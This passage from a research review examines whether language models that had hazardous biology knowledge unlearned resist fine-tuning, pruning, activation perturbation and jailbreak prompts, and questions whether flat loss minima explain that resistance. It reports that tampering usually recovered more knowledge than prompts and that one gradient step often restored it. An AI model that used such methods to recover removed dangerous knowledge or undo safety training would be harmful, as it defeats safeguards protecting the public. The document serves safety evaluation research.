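Tampering recovered far more knowledge than prompts did. Only one method, tamper attack resistance, withstood tampering, and the model it produced often struggled to write fluently. One fine-tuning attack trained a small set of added weights, and another trained all weights. Across all 65 models, the better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack in 64 cases, and a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a prompt attack might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

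A cautious estimate does not necessarily show which models are more vulnerable. Among the eight unlearned models in the table, the gains from the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack have a correlation of only about 0.4, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. In the full set, Che and colleagues found positive correlations between the best prompt attack and four kinds of tampering: perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. But the prompt attacks correlated more strongly with each other, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97.

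Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack works. The paper reports that $r$ rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors, although the matching plot in its appendix shows $R^2$. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks work on average.

Three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the attack results, explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks. Che and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. Part of the shared variation may simply reflect their measure, the rise in accuracy after an attack. A checkpoint from early in unlearning retains most of its biology knowledge, so its accuracy cannot rise much under any attack. They reduce this problem by giving less weight to models that unlearned poorly. But most of the 65 models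 come from eight training runs, and Che and colleagues caution that the models are not independent.

They repeated the analysis on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again usually beat the prompt attacks, but with only nine models they found no reliable correlation between the success rates of the two. Tampering success did correlate well with that of Cascade, a private attack that uses several turns of conversation. On a separate biology test from the UK institute, tampering results added little information beyond WMDP scores, except for results from pruning and from fine-tuning on unrelated text.

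### Similar pattern, unproven mechanism

Neither study measured flatness numerically. Fan and colleagues plotted the loss on the forget set along two random directions and saw smoother surfaces with SAM and its alternatives. Stutz and colleagues had found such plots unreliable for comparing image classifiers. Che and colleagues measured how much knowledge an attack recovered, which depends on the loss far from the starting weights as well as near them.

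Fine-tuning can move a model's weights much farther than the SAM radius of 0.01, so flatness within that radius cannot guarantee that unlearned knowledge stays suppressed. The Adam optimiser's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate. At 0.0000025, the lowest rate that Fan and colleagues tried for unlearning, that step has a length of about 0.21 in a model with seven billion weights. This is about 20 times the SAM radius, and fine-tuning takes many steps.

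SAM could still slow relearning by reducing the slope of the forget loss, so that the first fine-tuning steps recover less. Fan and colleagues give a stronger argument, that training drives the curvature along the gradient to zero, but it does not follow from their equations. If $u$ is the direction of the gradient and $H$ the Hessian of the forget loss, setting the gradient of their approximate SAM loss to zero gives

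$$Hu = -\frac{\nabla\ell_f}{\rho}.$$

This is nonzero because they assume that $\nabla\ell_f$ is nonzero. Their evidence that SAM slows relearning does not depend on this argument, but the reason could be a smaller slope rather than a flatter minimum.

Another possible reason that some models resist both fine-tuning and hostile prompts is that unlearning removed more of the knowledge, which would make both attacks harder whatever the curvature. If unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and only blocks its use, either kind of attack can remove the block. Che and colleagues found that a single gradient step raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step is unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

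The language-model results therefore support a version of the weight-perturbation claim, at least for unlearning, but they do not show that flatness causes the resistance to hostile prompts. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to make multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, unlearn hallucinations in a way that survives relearning. It cites SAM's results against input attacks as part of its motivation. Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so others could measure the flatness of the forget loss in each and check whether it predicts resistance to hostile prompts better than the amount of knowledge recovered by fine-tuning does.
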